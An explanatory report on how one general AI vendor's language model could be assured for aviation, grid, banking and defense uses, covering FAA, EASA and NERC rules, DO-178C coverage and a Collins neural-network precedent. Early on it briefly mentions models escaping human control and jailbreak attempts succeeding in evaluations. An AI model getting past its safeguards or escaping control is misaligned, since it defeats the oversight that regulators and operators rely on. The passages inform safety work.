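# Safety assurance for one AI product sold to aviation, energy, finance and defense

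## What does it mean to assure one AI product for several regulated sectors?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions, summarize documents and draft plans on almost any subject. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train these models at great cost and sell them across many sectors, sometimes with small variations for a particular market. Such a company is a general AI vendor, and the trained model it supplies to all its customers is the base model. Each customer builds a system around the base model with its own data, screens, staff and procedures, and the complete system is the sector application.

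In aviation, electric power, banking and defense, an authority has a say in whether people may rely on a new system. In the United States, the four authorities check different things, and nobody wrote their rules for a single product used in all four sectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses how bad a failure could be and whether the developers worked carefully enough given that severity. Grid regulators check whether a power company complied with mandatory reliability standards. Bank supervisors assess how well a bank understands and questions the models it uses. Military testers have ordinary troops use a system and see whether they can do their job with it.

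The vendor would prefer to make its safety case once, but each customer has to make its own, for a system it only partly built. The more customers can rely on the vendor's work, the less they have to spend on repeating tests. But relying on it also creates a safety risk, because a check may never be done if all four customers assume somebody else has done it.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Upstream safety concerns the general model, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Downstream safety is the older discipline of safety engineering, which starts from a place, a task and the people who could get hurt. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail resident, while in a factory the most important safeguard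 for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they come near.

Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while attempts to talk a general model past its safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time in some evaluations. McDermid and colleagues don't call this gap hopeless, because the importance of such a success rate depends on how the model is used, which upstream tests mostly leave out. The rate may matter less, for example, when the user is a pilot who asks about altitudes and isn't trying to trick the program.

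### Assurance, testing, compliance and certification

Suppose an airline wants a program that advises pilots on cruise level, the altitude at which an airliner spends most of a flight. Testing means running the program, perhaps on the records of ten thousand past flights, and counting how often its advice was wrong. Compliance means meeting a particular rule, such as one on how developers must record software changes. Certification is a formal act by an authority. For a new airplane design, under the rules in the FAA's *Notice 8110.119*, the applicant must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify that it has complied. The FAA then examines the material and makes its own finding.

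Assurance, the broadest of the four terms, means giving justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements. It draws on tests, often includes compliance, and can lead to a certificate, though much assurance is done where nobody issues certificates.

A certificate can also be genuine but irrelevant. MeriTalk reported that the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok are accredited at Impact Level 5, which clears them to handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that falls short of secret). The accreditation determines which documents a mechanic may paste into the program, but it doesn't cover whether the program's advice about a worn gearbox is any good.

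An assurance case is the usual way to combine the different kinds of material, and it is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The conclusion has to concern an outcome, so a writer who reports that the developers followed a standard or ran the best available tests must also explain why that makes the system acceptable in that setting. The explanation must persuade a reader who starts by presuming the system is unsafe.

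Here is an invented case in three lines, for a program that helps a power company plan outages, the periods when crews take a line out of service to work on it:

- Claim: when trained planners in this control room use the assistant, no more conflicting outages reach the final schedule than before.
- Argument: the planners still put every schedule through the same engineering study, which does not use the language model, so a mistake by the assistant has to get past a check that does not share its weaknesses.
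- Evidence: a replay of last year's outage requests with the assistant switched on, and logs showing that planners released no schedule without the study.

Hardly anything in those lines concerns the base model. The argument depends on the engineering study and the planners' habits, and both belong to the power company. The vendor could add useful evidence, such as how often the model misreads a date in a table, but it could not write the claim. A critic would probably challenge the second line. If the assistant also prepares the inputs to the study, the check is no longer independent of what it checks, and the case needs a different argument.

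Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some engineers think they create false confidence because a sound one is hard to write and review. Most practitioners still consider them effective.

### What each authority judges

None of the four regulatory regimes has an agency that can examine a general model and declare it fit for a whole sector, such as aviation or banking.

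The FAA approves software as part of the aircraft or equipment that contains it. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware* defines a "product" as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) apply to software within a project to approve an aircraft design, a change to one, or a piece of equipment. Even a tool that engineers use to write or check the software receives credit only "within the context of a specific airborne system".

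In banking, responsibility rests with the institution. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, leaves each bank responsible for its own practices because a similar model at two banks may present different risks. It covers models that banks buy from vendors, but a footnote excludes generative AI, and therefore language models, and leaves the choice of controls to the bank.

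Electric grid standards bind the companies that own and run the high-voltage network, and military testing covers complete systems that an armed service plans to field.

| Sector | Object of judgment | Who judges | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | An aircraft, engine, propeller or item of equipment, including its software; for an application on a pilot's tablet, the airline's use of it | FAA | The applicant, usually a manufacturer; for the tablet, the airline |
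| Electric grid | A registered company's compliance with mandatory reliability standards | North American Electric Reliability Corporation and its regional bodies, under a federal regulator | The registered company |
| Banking | The bank's own management of the risk from its models | The bank's own reviewers, then its federal supervisors | The bank |
| Defense | A complete military system in the hands of typical users | Military operational testers, with Pentagon oversight of larger programs | The program office that acquires the system |

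The last column lists the regulated party, which is the organization that answers to the authority. This is usually the vendor's customer. A vendor could itself apply for approval of a piece of aircraft equipment, but the FAA would then judge the equipment.

Aviation has two entries because the FAA treats tablets that pilots carry differently from instruments in the panel. The FAA's circular *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) covers operators' use of these tablets, which replace paper charts and manuals. In a draft of the circular, the FAA limited the tablets to applications whose failure would be at most a minor hazard, and did not require those applications to be certified as part of the aircraft's design. The same model giving the same advice could therefore fall under either procedure, depending on what it connects to and what harm a failure could cause.

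### One hosted model, four customers

An imaginary product makes the differences easier to follow. It is a hosted language model, meaning it runs on the vendor's computers and customers use it over a network. The vendor sells it to an aircraft equipment maker, a grid operator, a bank and a branch of the armed forces.

Use (a) is advice to pilots on cruise level. The program uses the aircraft's weight, the winds and the route to suggest a climb or descent that would save fuel. The pilot decides whether to ask air traffic control for it. In the worst credible failure, the crew accepts a level too high for the aircraft's weight, and the aircraft loses some of its margin above stalling speed and has to descend.

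NASA built a program that does nearly this job without a language model. *Developing an Onboard Traffic-Aware Flight Optimization Capability for Near-Term Low-Cost Implementation* (Wing, Ballin and colleagues) describes tablet software that reads data from the aircraft's systems but cannot send any back, and continually looks for better routes and altitudes. In simulation it saved about one to four minutes and 50 to 550 pounds of fuel per flight. NASA concluded from a hazard analysis that a failure would probably rate as "No Effect" and at worst as "Minor". A fully installed version that could exchange flight plans with the aircraft's own computers would become part of the certified aircraft and cost far more to approve. A language model on the tablet might not get the same rating as NASA's program, because it can produce a fluent, plausible argument for a bad suggestion.

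In use (b), an assistant in a grid control room helps staff plan outages by comparing requests from maintenance crews, looking for clashes and drafting a schedule. The most worrying failure is a missed clash that leaves two lines out of service together. If a third line then trips in a storm, the remaining lines can overload, and operators must quickly cut off some customers to stop the blackout from spreading. RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a page of news summaries, includes a small example of such a cutoff from August 2025, when equipment failures at a substation took 20 megawatts of demand in Baltimore offline for about half an hour. A missed clash on a day of high demand could cause a much larger outage.

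In use (c), the bank has the model review suspicious transactions. Older software flags unusual payments, and the model reads the file on each one and recommends either closing it or passing it to an investigator. In the worst credible failure, the model has or develops a blind spot for one pattern of laundering and recommends closing every file that fits it. Criminals then move money for months while the bank fails in its legal duty to report them. No one is directly physically hurt, and the failure may go unnoticed for a year.

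Use (d) is maintenance planning for a military fleet, which means deciding which vehicles or aircraft go into the workshop, in what order, and which inspections can wait. At worst, the model postpones the inspection of a part near the end of its life, the part breaks in service, and the crew dies. A milder error, repeated across the fleet, could leave too few vehicles or aircraft ready when a commander needs them.

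The same error rate would have very different consequences in different sectors. If the model gave a bad answer once in a thousand requests, a pilot who consulted it twice a flight would get one about every 500 flights, with a copilot and a flight computer available to catch it. A bank that sent it 10,000 files a day would get about ten bad answers a day. There is also no reason to expect the same error rate in both, since the pilot and the bank would make very different kinds of requests.

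### Vendors already in several sectors

Parts of this example already exist. On January 6, 2026, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) announced an agreement with Microsoft. MISO runs a grid that serves 42 million people in 15 US states and Manitoba, Canada, according to Global Transmission's *MISO and Microsoft collaborate on unified data platform* (2026). Its plans include forecasting, long-range transmission planning and AI that helps "detect, diagnose and respond to grid conditions", according to a statement carried by the American Public Power Association. Operators and engineers will also get Microsoft 365 Copilot, the same assistant that Microsoft sells to offices everywhere. MISO expects some work that took weeks to take minutes, which also leaves less time for a person to spot a mistake.

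Microsoft is also seeking customers in the industry beyond MISO. Its *DTECH 2026* (2026), an account of a utility trade show, presents the company's AI as a way to move utilities in general "from pilots to production". Google is in the same market. Energy Central's *Microsoft works with major US electric grid operator to modernize the Midwest* notes that Google was working with PJM, another large American grid operator, before Microsoft signed with MISO. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a forecasting partnership between Google and the utility Santee Cooper.

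Google also sells to the armed forces. Its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service, which opened in December 2025. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would follow, and military versions of ChatGPT and Grok went live there on August 31. Fortune (2026) reported that the service had 1.7 million users by then, in a workforce of about 3 million. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the Pentagon's stated uses for ChatGPT, which include planning and logistics. Those uses are close to use (d), but far from letting a model decide which inspections can wait.

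These announcements show that one vendor serves several of the sectors, but they are weaker evidence that the same model does. The Pentagon has a special version of Gemini, and MISO named Microsoft's products and platforms but not the models inside them. One of those platforms, Microsoft Foundry, lets customers choose among models from several developers, so a grid operator may depend on a model that Microsoft supplies but another company trained.

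Cockpit use is further behind, and both examples here are research. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator, where it used aircraft manuals, FAA directives, weather and live flight data to advise pilots in emergencies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal to have a model help generate flight plans around hazardous winds. For banks, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies assume "widespread use" of vendors' products, but they mean models of all kinds, so use (c) should be treated as plausible rather than documented.

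Selling one model into several sectors also creates a danger that no single customer can easily see. Suppose an update makes the model slightly more likely to read 03/04 as April 3 instead of March 4. Starting on the day of the update, the pilot's program may pick up the wrong forecast, the grid planner the wrong outage window, the bank the wrong order of payments and the military workshop the wrong inspection date. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one defect or event causes the joint failure of several systems that people had counted on to be independent. McDermid and colleagues raise a similar worry about booking systems for every mode of transport going wrong in the same way at the same time. They point out that a sector's regulator has neither the legal power nor the staff to investigate risks outside its domain, and they would give that job to national AI regulators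 working alongside the existing ones.

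## What does aviation require?

Aviation engineers start with what could happen to the aircraft and work back to the software. They list the functions on board and consider what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned. The Air Current, an aviation news service, lists this step in its glossary as the functional hazard assessment. The worst credible effect of a failure then determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the developers must produce.

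### From hazard to evidence

Two documents cover most of this chain. ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers use it to assign a design assurance level to each function, and then to each item (a piece of hardware or software) that helps perform the function. DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, covers the software. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes DO-178C as the primary document that the FAA, Transport Canada and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) use to approve commercial aerospace software.

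Both documents are accepted means of compliance, not laws. A company that follows them knows in advance that the authority will accept its method, but it can use a different method if it can justify it to the authority.

For large passenger airplanes, the chain runs as follows. The probabilities come from the authorities' guidance on system safety, and the counts from DO-178C.

| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
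|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: a significant loss of margin or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor: a slight loss of margin or slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D | 26 | 2 |
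| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result that the developers must demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. If an objective requires independence, someone other than the author must check the work.

Engineers calculate the probability of a failure mostly from the rates at which hardware breaks. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. No test program could measure a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). Authorities therefore accept careful development in place of a measured failure rate, and a level A approval contains no figure for how often the software will fail.

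The steepest drop in the table is between levels C and D. At level D, developers test the program against its high-level requirements and mostly don't have to check its internal structure. This matters a great deal for neural networks because their internal structure is the hardest part to check.

The level also depends on the design around the item. Under ARP4754B, if two independently developed items would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, engineers may develop each at level B instead of level A.

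For the cruise-level adviser in use (a), the required software level would depend on how reliably the crew catches a bad suggestion. If the pilots nearly always notice that the aircraft is too heavy for the proposed altitude, the failure is minor and the software needs level D, with 26 objectives. If assessors concluded that a fluent explanation could persuade a tired crew to accept a bad suggestion, they might rate the failure as major, which would raise the number of objectives to 62.

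### Traceability and coverage

Much of the work at levels A to C is traceability, an unbroken set of links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Suppose the aircraft maker requires that the adviser never suggest a flight level above the maximum for the aircraft's current weight. A software engineer writes a more detailed requirement that the software look up the maximum for this weight and air temperature and suppress any suggestion above it. A few lines of code implement that requirement, and a test enters the weight of a heavy aircraft and confirms that no suggestion above the maximum appears. A reviewer can follow the links from the requirement to the code, or trace any line of code back to the reason it is there.

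Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests run. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

How finely they have to look depends on the level. Take a program that offers a climb when the aircraft's weight is within the limit (W) and the climb either saves fuel (F) or reaches smoother air (S). In code, the decision is "W and (F or S)". Four tests are enough for the strictest measure:

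| Test | W: weight within limit | F: saves fuel | S: smoother air | Climb offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Level C requires statement coverage, meaning every line has run. Test 1 is enough, because it reaches the line that displays the offer. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires the decision to come out both ways, so tests 1 and 2 suffice. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in W, tests 1 and 3 only in F, and tests 3 and 4 only in S, and the result flips in each pair. These four tests are enough for the three conditions, which have eight possible combinations. With ten conditions, the minimum is normally 11 tests out of 1,024 combinations.

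The stricter measure finds faults that the weaker ones miss. If a wiring mistake left S permanently at "no", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 4 would fail.

Complete coverage can still miss mistakes. Suppose the programmer misplaced the parentheses and wrote "(W and F) or S". All four tests would still pass and coverage would be complete, yet the program would offer a climb to an overweight aircraft whenever the air above was smoother. A test with W at "no" and S at "yes" would expose the mistake, and an engineer working from the maximum weight requirement would probably write one. Coverage is a check on the tests, which in turn depend on good requirements.

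### Why this breaks on a neural network

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called parameters that a training process adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples. A network that suggests cruise levels might take in weight, temperature and wind, multiply and add them a few thousand times, and produce an altitude. The code is a short loop that engineers can trace and test in the ordinary way, but a network that recognized birds would use the same loop. Everything specific to cruise levels is in the parameters, and nobody wrote a requirement for any of them.

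Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, concluded that neither a neural network's layers and parameters nor its individual lines of code represent design choices that can be traced to a requirement. A reviewer who asks why a parameter has a particular value can learn only that it was set by training.

Coverage fails in a more misleading way because each input passes through the whole network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers can therefore reach 100% coverage with a single test case. For example, a network might behave well for light aircraft in cold air but suggest dangerous altitudes for heavy aircraft in hot air. One test with a light aircraft on a cold day would run every line and use every neuron. In conventional software, untested behavior often shows up as code that never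 ran, but coverage of the network gives no such sign.

The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance of machine learning systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. An FAA research plan says that low-level traceability and repeatable testing are neither appropriate nor feasible for many AI technologies.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concerns neural networks whose parameters stay frozen after training. On suitable hardware, a frozen network gives the same output for the same input every time, but that output can still be wrong every time for an input that nobody tested. Unpredictability is therefore not the main obstacle for the networks that companies are now trying to certify, although many accounts present it that way. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026),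 for instance, contrasts standards that assume deterministic behavior with AI that is adaptive and non-deterministic, a description that fits only some systems.

A mathematical proof would make testing unnecessary. Researchers have proved exact safety properties of a small network for avoiding midair collisions. But the general problem is NP-complete, so the computation needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a large language model has.

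### Learning assurance

EASA calls for learning assurance. This is the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and performs well on new inputs. Learning assurance traces requirements to data, much as DO-178C traces them to code.

The lifecycle takes its shape from a diagram that engineers have used for decades. In a V-shaped process, they work down one side from system requirements to code and up the other through increasingly broad tests. EASA adds another V for learning, and the two together form a W. For a cruise-level network, the added work would go roughly like this:

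1. Engineers define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work. It might cover certain aircraft weights, temperatures and altitudes.
2. They collect data across the whole range, check its accuracy and labels, and divide it into sets for training, for tuning and for final testing.
3. They train the network on the ground and record the data, settings and software used, so that an auditor can reconstruct how this version came about.
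4. They measure its errors on the test data, try small disturbances of the inputs, and estimate how much worse it could do on new data.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion hasn't degraded it.

*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often prune connections or store parameters with fewer bits to fit a network into a small device. The installed network can then differ slightly from the tested one. Once engineers freeze the final version, any change reopens the whole qualification process.

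EASA also requires explainability, and it distinguishes the explanation an engineer needs to find a fault from the one a pilot needs to judge a suggestion. An engineer may want to know which inputs drove the output, while a pilot probably wants to know that the proposed flight level assumes 40 tons of payload.

Step 4 is the weak point because EASA expects a quantified limit on how badly the model can generalize, and the limits that theory provides for large networks are often too loose to be useful. EASA (2024) published the results of a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet this and related objectives. The project identified and assessed some methods and proposed a development pipeline, but it didn't produce standard generalization limits that engineers can look up.

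### The Collins cruise-level network

A neural network built by Collins Aerospace has been through much of this process with the FAA, and its job is almost exactly use (a). The function, called Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The network is compact and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation.

Collins chose the function because so little could go wrong. It only makes recommendations, a pilot always decides, and the company and the FAA could classify it at level D. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function wasn't a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

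Level D had another advantage, though Bezzecchi and colleagues don't give it as a reason. At that level, DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing of individual lines of code. Because these two techniques, which fail on neural networks, weren't required, the discussion could concentrate on data and performance.

Collins began with a white paper that contained:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
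- the origin and preparation of the training data, with the training procedure and tools;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then negotiated an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant agree on how to handle a question that existing guidance does not answer. The approved paper records a means of compliance for this network under several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network had to meet the full assurance required at its level, even though it was only one component of a larger software system.

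The FAA thus accepted a way of showing compliance for one small, frozen network with a narrow job. This agreement on evidence does not approve a finished unit or give general permission for neural networks in cockpits. The most detailed account comes partly from the applicant, because Cofer works for Collins. Still, the agreement is a precedent that weakens the view that the present rules exclude machine learning altogether.

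If a language model did the same job, engineers would have to define the acceptable range of questions and find a way to score the answers before they could start on the list above. The Collins network takes in a handful of numbers and outputs a recommendation that engineers can compare with the conventional algorithm's. A language model might take in free text and produce a paragraph of advice.

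### Two routes to approval

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the American approach as applications first and the European approach as standards first. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA keeps the existing process where it works, uses issue papers where it doesn't, and plans to write broader standards from experience. The agency gives priority to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, over "learning" AI, which changes in service. It also favors starting with low-criticality functions and lower-risk operations such as drones and cargo flights.

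In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has named the properties that it expects applicants to specify and demonstrate for a trained model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- its behavior both inside and outside its operational design domain;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence behind these figures;
- its sensitivity to small changes in input;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

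EASA set out its AI framework before approving its first AI applications. The framework classifies AI by the role left to people. At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, a person and the AI work together, and the AI may act under human oversight. At level 3, advanced automation runs with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from design assurance levels, and a level 1 assistant can still be part of a safety-critical function.

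At first, EASA would accept only models developed by offline supervised learning, which means training on the ground from examples with known correct answers. It also excluded any machine-learning component with items at design assurance level A or B.

The routes differ less in practice, because EASA has also worked with early applicants through special conditions and project-specific review documents, much as the FAA uses issue papers. The American route produced a worked example sooner, but a second applicant can't be sure of getting the same terms as Collins. The European route gives everyone the same list of objectives, but applicants face a long wait.

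EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as technical guidance on making AI trustworthy, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Bello and colleagues gave the end of 2027 as the completion date for the rulemaking task.

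EASA is developing its technical guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by correct answers), symbolic AI and level 3 applications. The consultation ran until August 12. The concept paper shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect, but it isn't a regulation.

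The difference between the routes costs manufacturers money because aircraft cross borders. For conventional software, the FAA and EASA accept the same standard, and a bilateral safety agreement lets each rely on much of the other's work. Machine learning has no shared standard yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies may have to certify twice, at a cost that could stop some products. In the meantime, they propose joint pilot projects and mutually acceptable issue papers. The US industry association AIA also wants regulators to recognize one another's safety findings under existing agreements. Both agencies have promised to cooperate, but that promise doesn't specify which evidence each will accept.

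### The missing standard

A single document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to fill the gap. It comes from a joint committee that EUROCAE and SAE formed in 2019, and it would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. It adopts the W-shaped lifecycle and treats a model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. After training and verifying the model, engineers return to DO-178C for the code that runs it.

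According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first edition covers only models trained by supervised learning that don't adapt in service, up to level C. That means levels C and D, since level E has no objectives. The committee did not agree on guidance for levels A and B. It also left out information security and human factors, which are both large subjects for a model that reads free text and talks to pilots.

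The standard's timetable has slipped. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee still planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning have target dates six months later, on June 30, 2027. Applicants will have to wait for this material to see how the committee would apply its own text.

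Once the standard is published, each authority still has to recognize it. EASA has worried mainly about whether it would be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA objects more fundamentally to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model, and would like more weight on what the finished model does.

This is probably the most important disagreement in aviation for a general AI vendor. Evidence about development depends on the vendor's records of training data, which it may not want to share and which it gathered long before any aircraft maker described a use. A customer could produce much of the evidence about the finished model if the vendor gave it a stable version to test. But the FAA's list also includes the completeness of the data, so the vendor would still have to be involved.

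Research has started on the levels the standard leaves out. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the center line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and wings photograph the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and the autopilot steers. The researchers assumed level A to make the exercise hard.

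Paul and colleagues base their argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for another means of compliance. A developer would have to show that the specified behavior is what people need (intent), that the product behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). For neural networks, innocuity serves some of the purposes that coverage serves in ordinary software. Paul and colleagues found the approach promising and called for further work on its robustness and practicality. The FAA sponsored the research, but the report is not FAA policy, and nobody has certified such a system based on it.

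### AI as a development tool

A language model can also help develop an aircraft without being installed on it. For example, engineers might have a model draft the code for a cockpit display. They then review the code against its requirements, test it, measure test coverage and have independent colleagues check the results, as they would for code written by a person. This evidence is about the code, so the model needs no approval.

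Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify the tool at one of five levels. A tool that writes airborne code could insert an error, so if its output is unverified, it needs the highest level, TQL-1, for level A software and TQL-4 for level D. A tool that only checks work can at worst miss an error, and usually needs TQL-5, the lowest level. If engineers also use its result to justify skipping another activity, the requirement rises to TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

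EASA (2026) took the same position on AI tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. A tool may not need qualification if people verify its output fully and independently, but a tool they rely on without such verification should be qualified in proportion to the risk.

"Independently" is a strict condition when one model does several jobs. Suppose a requirement applies "above 29,000 feet" and the model treats this as "at or above". If the model writes both the code and the tests with that meaning, every test will pass even though the program is wrong at exactly 29,000 feet. An engineer who writes separate tests from the requirement might catch the error, as might a reviewer who compares the model's tests with the original wording. But a reviewer who has to check hundreds of tests a week could miss it.

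Qualifying a language model to do work that nobody checks would be much harder than using one whose output is verified. At TQL-5, engineers would have to state what the tool must detect and show that a fixed version does so in their own working environment. That is conceivable for a narrow task, such as finding violations of a coding rule. At TQL-1, they would have to develop the tool itself with rigor close to that of level A software. A language model used as a development tool would then have the same problem of untraceable parameters as one running on the aircraft.

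### What a hosted language model could be approved for today

AI vendors can already sell products for engineering work that undergoes conventional verification, and this is the easiest aviation market for a general AI vendor. The vendor can update the model during a project because the verification evidence covers the output rather than the model. Companies are already building for this market. Xcert AI, a finalist in an EASA competition that Ryan describes, helps engineers work through certification requirements.

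Advice on a pilot's tablet is the most plausible operational use, since the FAA's tablet procedure allows minor-hazard applications without DO-178C approval. The hazard assessment would have to cover bad advice given confidently as well as a blank screen, and the crew would have to work without the model whenever the connection dropped. Another finalist, FOR-DEC AI, is meant to help crews organize information and compare options. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, emphasizes that the pilot still makes the decisions, which is also why the Collins function stayed at level D.

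An installed function at level D is possible in principle, since the FAA will consider an issue paper for a new technology, but the hosted product in its ordinary form would be a poor candidate. The vendor may change the model or the computers it runs on without the aircraft maker's agreement, while EASA expects an analysis of any change to the platform that runs an approved model. Hosted models also often give different answers to identical questions. Following the Collins precedent would require the vendor to supply a frozen version on controlled hardware and the applicant to confine it to a small, testable set of requests. These restrictions would remove much of what makes the hosted product cheap and general.

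At level C, the limits of ED-324 would also apply. Language models first learn to predict the next word, and a determined applicant could argue that this is supervised learning, with the next word as the correct answer. But vendors usually then train the models with reinforcement learning, which the first edition of ED-324 excludes. For levels A and B, neither the draft standard nor EASA's initial guidance offers a route to approval for any neural network.

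A different design could require less of the model. Conventional software could calculate the cruise level, read the aircraft's weight directly from its sensors or flight computer, and block any altitude above the limit. The language model would only interpret the pilot's question and explain the result. It could no longer put an unsafe altitude on the display, but its mistakes could still confuse the crew, so the hazard assessment would have to cover misleading explanations. This protection would be lost if the model also supplied the weight used in the calculation.

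## What do the electric grid's standards require?

A power company has to follow mandatory reliability standards, and auditors check afterwards whether it did. It doesn't need approval for the software in its control room comparable to what an aircraft maker needs from the FAA before its product enters service.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose a nonprofit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write the grid's standards. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC certifies one organization to develop mandatory standards and decides whether to approve them. Congress added section 215 in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people.

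### From draft to enforceable rule

FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one, but it can't write the text itself. In July 2026, for example, FERC directed NERC to file standards for data centers and other large computing sites, as Patel reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC drafted them and put them to an industry ballot. By October they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). They would cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, Patel wrote in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

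These rules cover AI only as a consumer of electricity. A general AI vendor with a large data center could therefore be subject to NERC's standards because of the power it draws, but have no duties under them for the advice its model gives to a control room.

Once FERC has approved a standard, NERC and six regional bodies enforce it, mainly through audits. FERC can also enforce it independently. The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Section 215 applies to the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage network, and NERC keeps a register of them. MISO is on the register, but selling software to MISO doesn't put Microsoft on it. If a supplier's product leads to a violation, the grid company is responsible and can only try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

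### What the standards check

Some of the standards govern how companies run the network. Transmission operators must study the next day's operations. At least every 30 minutes, they must also assess whether the network is within its limits and would stay within them if equipment failed. Regional coordinators must have a process for reconciling planned outages, and the people at the real-time desks must hold a NERC certificate. The critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover the security of the computers the network depends on.

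Neither group contains a test of whether an AI model's advice is correct. The closest is TOP-010, which requires transmission operators to have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments. But each operator chooses its own criteria, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy.

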